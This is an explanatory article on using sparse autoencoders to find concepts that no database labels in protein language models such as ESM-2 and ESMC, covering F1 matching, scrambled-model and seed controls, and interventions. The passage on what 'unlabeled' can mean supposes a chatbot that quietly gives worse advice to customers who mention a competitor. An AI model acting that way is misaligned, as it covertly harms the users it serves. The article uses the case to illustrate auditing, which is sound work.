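# Finding concepts in a model's internals that no label describes

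## How learned features are found and checked against known labels

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work involves looking for concepts, meaning properties of an input that the network represents in its internal numbers, such as whether a stretch of protein binds zinc or a sentence is in French. Researchers usually verify a concept they find by comparing it with labels that people attached to the data beforehand. They can't check an unnamed concept this way because it has no label, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on raw data to represent only the concepts that people have named.

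Proteins are a good starting point because biologists have labeled many of them in detail. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, and can be written as a string with one letter per residue. A protein language model trains on these strings much as a language model trains on text. Meta's ESM-2 models learn to fill in the residues hidden during training, about 15 percent of the total, without being given labels for concepts such as binding sites. The smallest ESM-2 model has eight million parameters and six layers, and each layer computes a vector of 320 numbers for every residue. This vector is called the activation, and if the model represents a concept at that layer, the activation must contain evidence of it.

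### From neurons to features

Examining the vector's 320 positions, or neurons, one at a time mostly fails to isolate concepts, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. The usual explanation is that a model that uses thousands of concepts, but has only 320 numbers to represent them, has to let them overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts apply to any one residue. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes the remedy as expanding a protein's representation from, say, 480 neurons to some 20,000 nodes, under a constraint that keeps it sparse.

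The tool that does this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets every negative result to zero. Its decoder takes the outcome, $\mathbf{h}$, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from it. In the notation of *PairSAE* (2026), which traces the idea to work on sparse dictionary learning in the 1990s:

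$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is much longer than $\mathbf{x}$. In *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), which set the pattern for most later work on proteins, it has 10,240 entries, 32 for each neuron. Each entry is a feature (many papers call it a latent), and a feature fires on a residue when its value there is above zero. Each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is one feature's direction in the 320-dimensional space. The second equation therefore means that an activation is roughly a fixed offset plus a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

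Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty, the sum of the sizes of all feature values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A feature therefore stays active only where it lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty. Without the penalty, an SAE with 10,240 entries for 320 numbers could copy its input, and we would learn nothing from the result. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, and theory does not determine the correct value. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer, with different penalties and learning rates, on activations from five million proteins. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty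 and fix the number of active features instead. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for the six-billion-parameter protein model ESMC in which exactly 64 of 16,384 features fire on each residue.

Training favors directions that reconstruct activations efficiently, and this loss includes no biological information. Whether those directions match anything a biologist would recognize therefore has to be tested separately.

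### The matching procedure

Simon and Zou compared every feature with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of the UniProt protein database. An annotation marks a residue or a stretch of residues as, for example, an active site, a zinc finger or a signal peptide. They sampled 50,000 proteins, turned the annotations into yes-or-no labels for each residue, and split the proteins into a validation half and a test half. They kept the 433 concepts that covered more than 10 separate stretches ("domains") or more than 1,500 residues in the validation half.

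A feature has a graded value and an annotation does not, so the next step makes the feature binary. Simon and Zou rescaled each feature so that its largest value over the 50,000 proteins was 1, and then counted it as "on" above a threshold, trying 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each threshold they computed two numbers. Precision is the share of the residues where the feature is on that carry the annotation. Recall would ordinarily be the share of annotated residues where the feature is on, but they replaced it with the share of annotated domains in which the feature is on at least once. The two combine into the F1 score,

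$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is high only when both are high. Each pair of feature and concept keeps its best threshold.

Feature 7653 shows why recall is counted per domain rather than per residue. It fires on two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test half, its precision is 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so firing on two positions gives a per-residue recall of only 0.011 and an F1 of 2 × 0.011 / 1.011, or about 0.022, even though the feature detects every domain. When recall is counted per domain, both recall and F1 are 1.

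The adjustment is sensible but generous, because a feature gets full recall by firing on just one residue in each domain. A match therefore shows that the feature fires reliably inside the labeled region, but not that the label describes what the feature represents. For example, feature 7653 picks out a pair of positions, while "tyrosine recombinase domain" is the name of the region around them.

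A feature can also match a label with low precision. Simon and Zou counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5, which requires a precision of just over one third if recall is 1. Almost two thirds of the residues where a feature fires could then lie outside the concept whose label it receives. Something similar happens with three features that all match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of transport proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One scores 0.998 and is specific to that family. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 and fire on beta barrels more broadly, so "beta barrel in general" would describe them better than the narrower label they received.

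Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found the opposite case in the same eight-million-parameter model. Four features had the same InterPro database label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fired on a different part of the domain: the two ends of a helical region, the middle of that region, the connecting pieces, and a further helical region. So a feature can pass the check against known labels and still represent a concept that has no label of its own.

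With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, there are about 4.4 million pairs per layer, each tried at five thresholds, so some could match by luck. Simon and Zou therefore selected the pairs with F1 above 0.5 on the validation half and counted only those that stayed above 0.5 on the test half, which guards well against chance. They had earlier chosen, from the 20 SAEs for each layer, the one whose features agreed best with Swiss-Prot concepts, and the test half does not correct for that choice. The choice is reasonable for a study of known biology but less natural for finding unnamed concepts, since they would have passed over an SAE that captured more of those and slightly fewer of the listed ones.

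### Two ratios that measure different things

The preprint reports that up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, and that 143 of the 433 concepts had a matching feature. The same procedure applied to neurons gave at most 46 matches per layer and covered 15 concepts, and an ESM-2 with shuffled weights gave no matches to Swiss-Prot concepts. *Nature Methods* published the study in 2025. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review by Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, gives the journal version's figure as 2,309 features instead of 2,548, with the 46 neurons and 143 concepts unchanged.

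The lower figure, 2,309 of 10,240 features, is preferable, but it still conflicts with another figure in the preprint. It equals 22.5 percent (2,548 would be 24.9), while the preprint also gives the share of features with a Swiss-Prot label as less than 20 percent. There are two likely reasons for the discrepancy. "Up to" refers to the best layer, while the 20 percent may describe all the layers together. Also, the count described in the methods section is of feature-concept pairs, so a feature matching two concepts would count twice. On any of these readings, roughly four in five features match no Swiss-Prot concept.

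There are 32 times as many features as neurons, which accounts for much of the fifty-fold difference in how many matched a concept (2,309 features against 46 neurons). As a share, 22.5 percent of the features matched, against 14.4 percent of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched, 143 by features and 15 by neurons, is better evidence that the SAE separates concepts that the neurons mix.

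The share of features that match a label is easy to confuse with the share of listed concepts that some feature matches, but the two can move in opposite directions, as a larger study shows. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the same F1 procedure, with a list of 476 concepts, to the three-billion-parameter and eight-million-parameter versions of ESM-2. It used two kinds of SAE: TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, and Matryoshka, in which nested groups of features must each rebuild the activation on their own. In the table, the rows with 320 and 10,240 units come from Simon and Zou (with the journal's feature count), and those with 20,480 come from Parsan and colleagues.

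| Model and units | Units | Matches (F1 above 0.5) | Matches per unit | Listed concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 8M, neurons | 320 | up to 46 | 14.4% | 15 of 433 (3.5%) |
| ESM-2 8M, SAE | 10,240 | up to 2,309 | 22.5% | 143 of 433 (33.0%) |
| ESM-2 8M, Matryoshka SAE | 20,480 | 287 | 1.4% | 72 of 476 (15.1%) |
| ESM-2 8M, TopK SAE | 20,480 | 844 | 4.1% | 95 of 476 (20.0%) |
| ESM-2 3B, TopK SAE | 20,480 | 2,461 | 12.0% | 233 of 476 (48.9%) |
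| ESM-2 3B, Matryoshka SAE | 20,480 | 2,677 | 13.1% | 233 of 476 (48.9%) |

Parsan and colleagues count matching pairs of features and concepts, so their number of matches per feature is an upper bound on the share of features with a label. That share is at most 13 percent in the large model, compared with about 22 percent in the small model from the earlier study. However, the share of listed concepts found is higher in the large model, at 49 percent compared with 33 percent.

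Comparing the two studies does not show how much of the difference comes from model size, because the small model itself scores 33 percent in one and at most 20 percent in the other. The studies use different concept lists and different SAEs, and the figure of 143 seems to pool all six layers. The comparison is cleaner within the second study, where going from eight million to three billion parameters with the same type of SAE raises the count from 95 concepts to 233. Most of the gain is in protein domains, where the large model covers about 76 percent of 256 concepts. It covers only five or six of 37 short motifs. Recall per domain is most lenient for long domains, so the scoring may account for part of that gap.

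The share of labeled features depends even more on what counts as a match, so a percentage of "interpretable" features means little without the rule used to count them. Setlur and colleagues called a feature annotated if a database label, a sequence motif, its position in the chain or the local shape of the protein backbone predicted where it fires better than shuffled data would, after a correction for the number of tests. Between 87 and 95 percent of features qualified, depending on the layer. But a feature fires on only about 1 percent of residues, so chance is not hard to beat. When they measured how well backbone shape predicts firing, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect score is 1, only 2 to 6 percent of the features with a geometric annotation scored above 0.6. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that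 predicts protein structures, counts a feature as interpretable if its F1 exceeds the score for shuffled labels by more than 0.05.

Neither ratio shows whether a dictionary has features for concepts missing from the list. Suppose a dictionary has 10,240 features, and 2,000 of them match 150 of the 433 listed concepts. The other 8,240 might all be fragments, duplicates or accidents of training, or 800 of them might represent real concepts that nobody has annotated. In both cases, the share of labeled features is 19.5 percent and the share of listed concepts found is 150 out of 433.

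The share of listed concepts that a search finds also does not measure coverage, if coverage means the share of the model's represented concepts that the search has found. When 290 of 433 listed concepts go unmatched, the SAE may have missed them or the model may never have represented them, and we cannot tell which from F1 scores alone.

### What "unlabeled" can mean

People use the word for at least three situations, and a method that suits one of them may be of no help in another.

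In the mildest case, a feature matches no label because its concept is missing from the list in use. Simon and Zou left several Swiss-Prot annotation types out of their quantitative comparison, including transmembrane regions and DNA-binding regions. A feature that fired exactly on the parts of proteins that cross a membrane would therefore have matched no label, though any biochemist could name it. Their feature 8386 detects a known structural motif, the hexapeptide beta helix, which has no Swiss-Prot annotation. The comparison also excluded rare concepts by requiring a minimum of 10 domains or 1,500 residues. In all these cases, a second database or an expert can supply the missing label.

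A concept may also be unknown to science. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2 and looked for features that predict properties such as a protein's heat stability or its location in the cell. Some predictive features had no known function, and the researchers hypothesized that these play a role in undescribed mechanisms. Much plausibly remains to be found, because curated lists grow slowly. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short linear motifs held only about 350 entries as of 2025, since each entry requires researchers to locate regions with a shared function by experiment and then align them. Checking a feature against a concept that no database contains requires a hypothesis and an experiment.

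Finally, a familiar concept can go unlabeled because the person searching did not think of it. This seldom matters with proteins, but it is the main worry with language models. For example, a chatbot might give slightly worse advice to customers who mention a competitor. This behaviour is easy to understand once someone describes it, and a few test conversations can confirm it. But an auditor would have no reason to include it in a list of suspected behaviours, and nothing like Swiss-Prot exists for everything a chatbot might do. In such cases, a search succeeds if it brings the behaviour to the auditor's attention.

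### What the check leaves unexamined

The largest group left over is the unmatched features, which fire on some inputs but don't pass the threshold for any annotation. In the best layer of Simon and Zou's model, at least 7,900 features pass it for none, though that count includes any that never fire. Some unmatched features may represent concepts that are unlabeled in one of the senses above, and others may be artefacts. Both kinds have F1 scores below 0.5, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

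The matching procedure uses only the feature values $\mathbf{h}$, so the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, never enters the comparison. To check the quality of their reconstructions, Simon and Zou fed them into ESM-2 in place of the original activations and measured how much its predictions worsened, on a scale where 0 percent corresponds to replacing the activations with zeros and 100 percent to leaving them intact. Their six SAEs scored between 98.4 and 100 percent. These scores suggest that the reconstructions preserve the model's average performance, but they are weaker evidence about rare concepts, because an average over many residues barely changes when the model loses information it needs for one protein in a hundred thousand.

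Dead features never, or almost never, fire on the data examined. A feature that never fires has no true positives, so it cannot match any label. Dead features are common enough that Parsan and colleagues added a term to the loss to reduce their number. However, a feature that stays at zero on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins may still fire on a kind of protein that the sample did not include.

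## Sorting the features that match no label

Roughly four in five features in Simon and Zou's dictionary match no Swiss-Prot concept. An unmatched feature can be any of four things, each recognizable by a different sign.

| What the feature may be | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| A gap in the database | The unlabeled proteins on which it fires closely resemble labeled ones, or a second database has the label |
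| A pattern finer or broader than any label, or of another kind | It fires in only some of the regions with a given label, or across the regions of several labels, or something other than a label predicts where it fires |
| A concept with no name yet | It fires on inputs that share something measurable, including inputs from outside the original sample, and neither databases nor experts have a term for it |
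| An artefact | It also appears in a model with scrambled weights, or fails to return when researchers retrain the SAE, or has no effect on the model's output |

None of these signs is conclusive. Nobody can observe directly that a concept has no name, so a feature goes in the third row only after the other explanations have failed. It makes sense to start with the databases, since searching them takes much less work than training new networks.

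The first two explanations can apply even to a feature that detects something real without error. Suppose a feature fires on one residue in each of a family's 100 domains and nowhere else. If the database labels only 30 of those domains, precision is 0.30, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.46, which is too low because a match requires an F1 above 0.5. If the database labels all 100 but the feature fires only in a subfamily of 20, precision is 1, recall is 0.20 and F1 is 0.33. A feature that fires throughout three families of equal size, each with its own label, has an F1 of exactly 0.5 against each label, so it also fails to match.

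### Gaps in the database

Simon and Zou found missing database labels while checking features that did match a label. When such a feature fires on an unlabeled protein, the scoring counts a false positive, but the mistake may be in the database. Their feature 939 fires on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in enzymes that break down nucleotide derivatives. All but one of the proteins with a high value for this feature had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the sequence around the firing residue looked much like the labeled motifs, and the protein's entry in InterPro, which pools annotations from many databases, included a Nudix motif. Feature 436 fires along about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a family of protein-cutting enzymes. It also fired on a protein whose S1 domain was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro. In both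 cases InterPro confirms that the protein contains the motif or domain, and the feature suggests where it is.

These two features had strong matches, and a few missing labels would not have made them unmatched. By the arithmetic above, a feature that detects a concept perfectly becomes unmatched only when the database labels a third of the concept's instances or fewer. Isolated omissions can therefore explain few unmatched features, and only a systematic gap can hide a concept altogether. A third feature comes closer to having such a gap. It fires next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes, the glycosyltransferases, bind a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion. Most of the proteins on which it fires have a text description of this activity but no labeled binding sites. Simon and Zou used the positions in one labeled protein to propose sites in the others, but note that these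 still need validation.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search for gaps in the labels. They compared 10,240 features with more than 20 annotation sources instead of one, aligned the protein structures around the places where each feature fires, and had a language model write descriptions. Aligning the structures can reveal a protein that has the same local shape as labeled proteins but lacks the label. The pipeline found at least 491 missing topology labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by their fold.

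They also ran the features on metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in the environment, often from organisms never grown in a laboratory. On these unannotated proteins, 615 features fired on consistently similar structures, which let the pipeline match at least 8,077 of the proteins to characterized ones.

Those 615 features are 6 percent of the dictionary. Their consistency on unfamiliar proteins is good evidence that they are not accidents of the Swiss-Prot sample. It is weaker evidence that they represent anything new, because each match links an unknown protein to a known one. It is also weak evidence against the other 94 percent, because a feature may track composition or position in the chain instead of shape, or may not fire on these proteins at all. Setlur and colleagues found that 64 to 91 percent of the features in their own ESM-2 dictionaries, depending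 on the layer, fired on a sample of 50,000 metagenomic families.

Gaps in the labels also lower the scores of features that do match. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures and then trained SAEs on its internal representations. Swiss-Prot labels matched 13.7 percent of the features in the main dictionary, compared with 1.1 percent in an untrained dictionary of the same size. They point out that the label scores are lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a negative. For example, if a feature fires at 100 sites, all correctly, but Swiss-Prot labels only 60 of them, the other 40 count as errors and the measured precision is 0.6 instead of 1.

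This reasoning is sound for precision but less so for recall, which is measured only on the labeled sites. Those may be the most typical cases, and a feature may detect typical cases best. A feature that fires at all 60 labeled sites and misses the 40 unlabeled ones gets a perfect score, although it finds only 60 percent of the sites. So F1 is a lower bound only if the unlabeled sites are no harder to detect than the labeled ones.

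### Patterns that no database records

Adding entries to a database won't help label a feature if the database doesn't record the kind of pattern the feature responds to. Swiss-Prot, for example, marks domains, sites and motifs, but a feature might respond to how the protein's backbone bends.

Setlur and colleagues tested this in ESM-2. They took 44 measurements of the 21-residue stretch around each residue, including the curvature and twist of the backbone, the number of contacts with other residues and the rough amino-acid composition. They then trained a classifier for each feature to predict from these measurements where the feature fires. Depending on the layer, the predictions beat chance for 84 to 94 percent of features, compared with 42 to 68 percent for predictions from InterPro labels for individual residues. These measurements therefore help predict many features that the InterPro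 labels do not.

Most of these predictions are weak, though. Only 2 to 6 percent of the geometrically annotated features scored above 0.6, and even at a threshold of 0.3 the share is only 5, 18 and 8 percent in layers 2, 4 and 6. For most features, backbone shape is only a clue to the pattern. The structures also came mainly from AlphaFold, which is itself a neural network, so the geometry is not a fully independent measurement. Setlur and colleagues did check a small subset against experimentally determined structures.

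Geometry is most useful for finding patterns finer than a label. Geometric measurements distinguished 59 to 78 percent of the features that share an InterPro label, depending on the layer. Neighboring features can also help interpret an unmatched one. Simon and Zou grouped features by the similarity of their directions, and one group contained three features for slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One fired on a helix and a sheet just before the catalytic loop, and the other two fired on separate regions near the loop. Another group had no Swiss-Prot labels, but its features fired on glycosyltransferases.

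How finely a dictionary divides a concept depends partly on the dictionary's size. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, an overview from the research institute behind the protein model ESMC, uses metal binding as an example. A small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. A feature in the small dictionary that is too broad to match any label could become several features that do match labels in the larger one, without any change in the model.

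Even a matched label can be misleading, as in models of gene activity. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity measurements from about 30 million individual cells. Each position in the input is a gene instead of a residue. For each feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes on which it is most active overlap more than expected by chance with any gene set in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Depending on the layer, 45 to 59 percent of Geneformer's features and 29 to 34 percent of scGPT's had such an overlap.

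Such an overlap shows that a feature's genes belong together, but genes can belong together for several reasons. Some are active at the same time without influencing each other. Others are controlled by the same transcription factor, a protein that turns genes on or off. If Geneformer's features captured this control, suppressing a transcription factor should change the features for the genes it regulates.

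Kendiukhov checked this with data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. But the changed features corresponded to the gene's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested. Retraining the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the count to 5 of 48, but none of the original three were among the five, which looks more like chance than partial success.

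The database of known targets is incomplete, so missing labels may also be lowering this figure. Still, the result suggests that the features mostly track genes whose activity rises and falls together. A feature named after a regulatory pathway may represent only this looser association.

Kendiukhov also looked at the features without annotations, which make up 41 to 55 percent of Geneformer's features, depending on the layer. In the four layers examined, only 2 to 3 percent of them formed clusters of unannotated features with similar gene lists, while 95 to 98.5 percent belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together and that included annotated ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 of these groups, and they contained nearly every feature, so almost any unannotated feature would share a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges this problem and concludes only that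 most of the unannotated features are not random noise.

### What a written description can establish

If no database has a suitable label for a feature, a language model can write one. Simon and Zou tried this on 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they selected proteins spanning its full range of values, plus ten on which it did not fire. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a description of the feature from a table listing each protein's Swiss-Prot information, the feature's highest value in that protein, and the residues on which it fired.

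The description also had to pass a held-out test. Claude received the description and Swiss-Prot information about a new set of proteins, but no feature values, and had to predict the feature's highest value in each protein. The median correlation between the predictions and the measured values was 0.72.

At a correlation of 0.72, the predictions account for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52), and half of the features did worse. Still, a description that merely sounded plausible would not have predicted much. How accurate a description was also had little to do with how well its feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11). Many unmatched features therefore seem to fire in a regular way that words can describe.

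However, a high score means less than it appears to when the concept has no name. Claude made one prediction per protein, so the description "fires on serine proteases" would score well even if the feature marks one unexplained residue that occurs only in serine proteases. The Swiss-Prot information was available both for writing the description and for testing it, which favors descriptions in familiar terms. Simon and Zou also had to exclude features with too few high-scoring proteins, and rare features are probably among the most likely to lack a name.

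The mix of test proteins also matters. If a feature fires on 1 protein in 1,000, a description might fit all of those but also 1 in 100 of the rest. A test with about ten non-firing proteins would include none of these false matches about 90 percent of the time. In a full database, though, the feature would fail to fire on roughly ten of every eleven proteins that fit the description.

According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of the main ESMC dictionary. The descriptions fall into 14 categories, and the largest are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). Eleven of the categories cover familiar biology and contain 16,113 features, while the other three contain the remaining 271.

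Far fewer features get a label under a stricter test. Lu and colleagues trained a dictionary of the same size on a different layer of the same ESMC model, and accepted a label only if the feature predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary did. They labelled 21.3 percent of the features this way. Error doesn't explain the whole gap between 21 and 100 percent, because free text can express more than a list of annotations can. But Biohub describes its pipeline as one that maps features onto known biology from protein databases, and such a pipeline will tend to produce a familiar-sounding description even for an artefact or an unnamed concept. Biohub's overview gives no held-out scores for the descriptions, so anyone who relies on one should test it first.

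A mistake in a feature description could spread widely. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* contains feature values for about 6.8 billion proteins and groups the proteins into 7.7 million clusters by feature similarity. Many of these proteins have no annotation, so the feature descriptions may be the first account of them that a biologist reads.

Good results with the features do not show that their descriptions are right. The enzyme study used the ESMC features to assign microbial enzymes to 161 classes, and was correct 78.9 percent of the time even when it used only the presence or absence of each feature. BLASTp, the standard tool for comparing protein sequences, was correct 80.5 percent of the time. The classifier learned only from feature values and known enzyme classes, so shuffling the descriptions would not have changed its accuracy.

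A description is best treated as a hypothesis about where a feature fires. It gains support if it correctly predicts where the feature fires on new proteins, preferably residue by residue and with test examples at their natural frequencies. Even a description that predicts well could be describing an artefact.

### Retraining on a scrambled model

Some features reflect patterns in the data that would show up even if the model had learned nothing. To find out which, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps its architecture and the range of its weights. They then ran the same proteins through the shuffled model and trained new SAEs on the activations.

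Hundreds of the new features, which matched no Swiss-Prot concept, were each strongly associated with one type of amino acid. This is probably because even a scrambled network receives a different input for each of the 20 amino acids, and enough of that difference remains in later layers for an SAE to pick it up. So a feature that fires on every cysteine is not evidence that ESM-2 has learned anything about cysteine.

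A researcher can also use this control on a single unmatched feature, by checking whether the scrambled model has a feature that fires on the same residues. The comparison has to use firing patterns because a direction in one model's activations has no meaning in the other's. If there is a counterpart, the original feature may still represent something real about the input, but the researcher cannot conclude that training put it there. If there is none, the feature passes this test, although it could still be an accident of how the SAE was trained.

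### Retraining from another seed

An SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Researchers can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed and see which features appear in both.

Finding the features that two dictionaries share requires a rule for deciding when two features are the same. Researchers usually pair the features of one dictionary with those of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the features twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings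 and both cosines exceeded 0.7.

The best-known result is from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds, and found that only about 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a sparsity penalty, like those of Simon and Zou, were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

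Several studies from 2026 changed something other than the seed, so their figures measure slightly different things. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. After training on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a TopK SAE shared 2 percent of its features with an SAE trained on 500 million. After 50 million tokens, the overlap was 29 percent. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the figures were 28 and 47 percent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, varied dictionary size instead, using two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. When they varied the training text, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features.

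These percentages depend on how strict the matching is. In Ghosh and colleagues' TopK-type SAE with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67 percent of features, but only 2 percent also had cosines above 0.7. The 67 percent includes some pairs that have little in common. In one pair with a cosine of around 0.5, one feature fired on words about medicine and the other on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features fired on comparatives, often before "than".

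Failure to recur between seeds isn't enough reason to discard a feature, because it can have causes unrelated to whether the concept is real, such as the training method. An ordinary SAE computes all its feature values in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a search for the best sparse set of values for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, the resulting dictionaries were 17.6 percent more consistent between seeds than the average of six types of SAE. A method could be consistently wrong, but in synthetic data with a known correct dictionary, consistency between seeds correlated with recovery of that dictionary at 0.90. Some features therefore probably fail to recur because ordinary SAEs don't find them reliably.

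The model may also represent something real that has no uniquely correct division into features. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that vary with the seed are clustered in small regions of activation space, and that these regions recur across seeds. For example, suppose the model uses all combinations of two directions, which span a plane. Many other pairs of directions span the same plane, so training an SAE with a different seed may produce a different pair. In that case the real finding is the group of features, because the individual features are partly arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, so losing them would do little harm on average.

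However, averages are a poor guide to rare concepts, and a feature may also fail to recur because its concept is rare. Peng and colleagues show mathematically that, if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, a dictionary too small to hold them all should recover those most common in its training data. A concept near the cutoff could therefore appear in one run and not in the next. Concepts that nobody has named are likely to be uncommon, so strictly requiring features to recur would remove many of those this kind of search is meant to find.

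Suppose, for illustration, that a feature for a real concept recurs in 60 percent of retrainings and an artefact in 10 percent, and that the two are equally likely at the outset. One failure to recur lowers the probability that the feature is real from 50 to 31 percent. Five failures in a row would lower it to under 2 percent if the runs were independent given which kind of feature it is. The runs are not independent for a rare concept, because whatever makes it hard to find in one run also makes it hard to find in the next.

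Recurrence across seeds does not prove that a feature is meaningful, either. The amino-acid features in the scrambled model would probably reappear under any seed, since the data produce them. Stability across layers can also mislead. Kendiukhov found that only 1.8 percent of the features in Geneformer's first layer had counterparts in four or more layers. Of those, 3.7 percent had annotations, compared with 59.6 percent of the more short-lived features.

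### Changing the feature and watching the output

A feature can pass both retraining tests and still have no effect on the model's predictions. To check, researchers change its value while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

Simon and Zou tested three features that fire on the glycines in collagen-like stretches, where every third residue is a glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden residue. Raising each feature's value at only the visible glycine increased the model's probability for glycine at both positions. Raising features that fire on glycine in general affected only the visible position. This is good evidence that the three features represent the repeating pattern and that ESM-2 uses it to make predictions.

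A large enough change to a model's activations will often alter its output somehow, so an intervention needs a control of the same size. Lu and colleagues ran this control for directions they had computed from labeled proteins, without an SAE. When they added the direction for RNA binding to the model's activations for proteins that lack this function, the model listed RNA binding for 76 percent of them. A random direction of equal size never had this effect. But the edits also made the model drop many of the functions it had already listed for a protein. Across the directions for five functions, it kept only 14 to 57 percent of those earlier functions, compared with 84 to 89 percent after a random change.

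The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues removed the direction for a function instead of adding it, the model still recognized that function in 88 percent of the proteins that have it, evidently because the information was available elsewhere in the model. Likewise, setting a feature to zero may seem to do nothing because other features carry the same concept.

An annotated feature's label can be used to predict what should change when the feature is set to zero. Kendiukhov set 50 annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, and divided the effect on the genes in each feature's annotation by the effect on all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specific effect, but that test used the same placeholder activity level for every gene, so it probably understates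 the true figure. Setlur and colleagues based their predictions on geometry. They set 200 ESM-2 features to zero, and in a significant share of cases the geometric property that best predicted a feature shifted more in the model's predicted contacts than it did for control features.

An unmatched feature has no such gene set or label, so before intervening on it, the researcher has to propose what it represents and state which change in the output would count against that proposal.

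## Ranking unmatched features and testing them as scientific hypotheses

Simon and Zou's best layer has at least 7,900 unmatched features. A biologist who spent an hour on each would need about four working years, not counting the tests for artefacts. Researchers therefore start from a question, such as which wing markings distinguish two butterflies or what a classifier relies on to detect a disease, and look first at the features most relevant to the answer.

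### Concepts given in advance and concepts still to be found

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument for using SAEs this way, responding to two discouraging evaluations from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another on an SAE's feature values. The classifier that used features did no better, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. In the other evaluation, Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response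 to such results.

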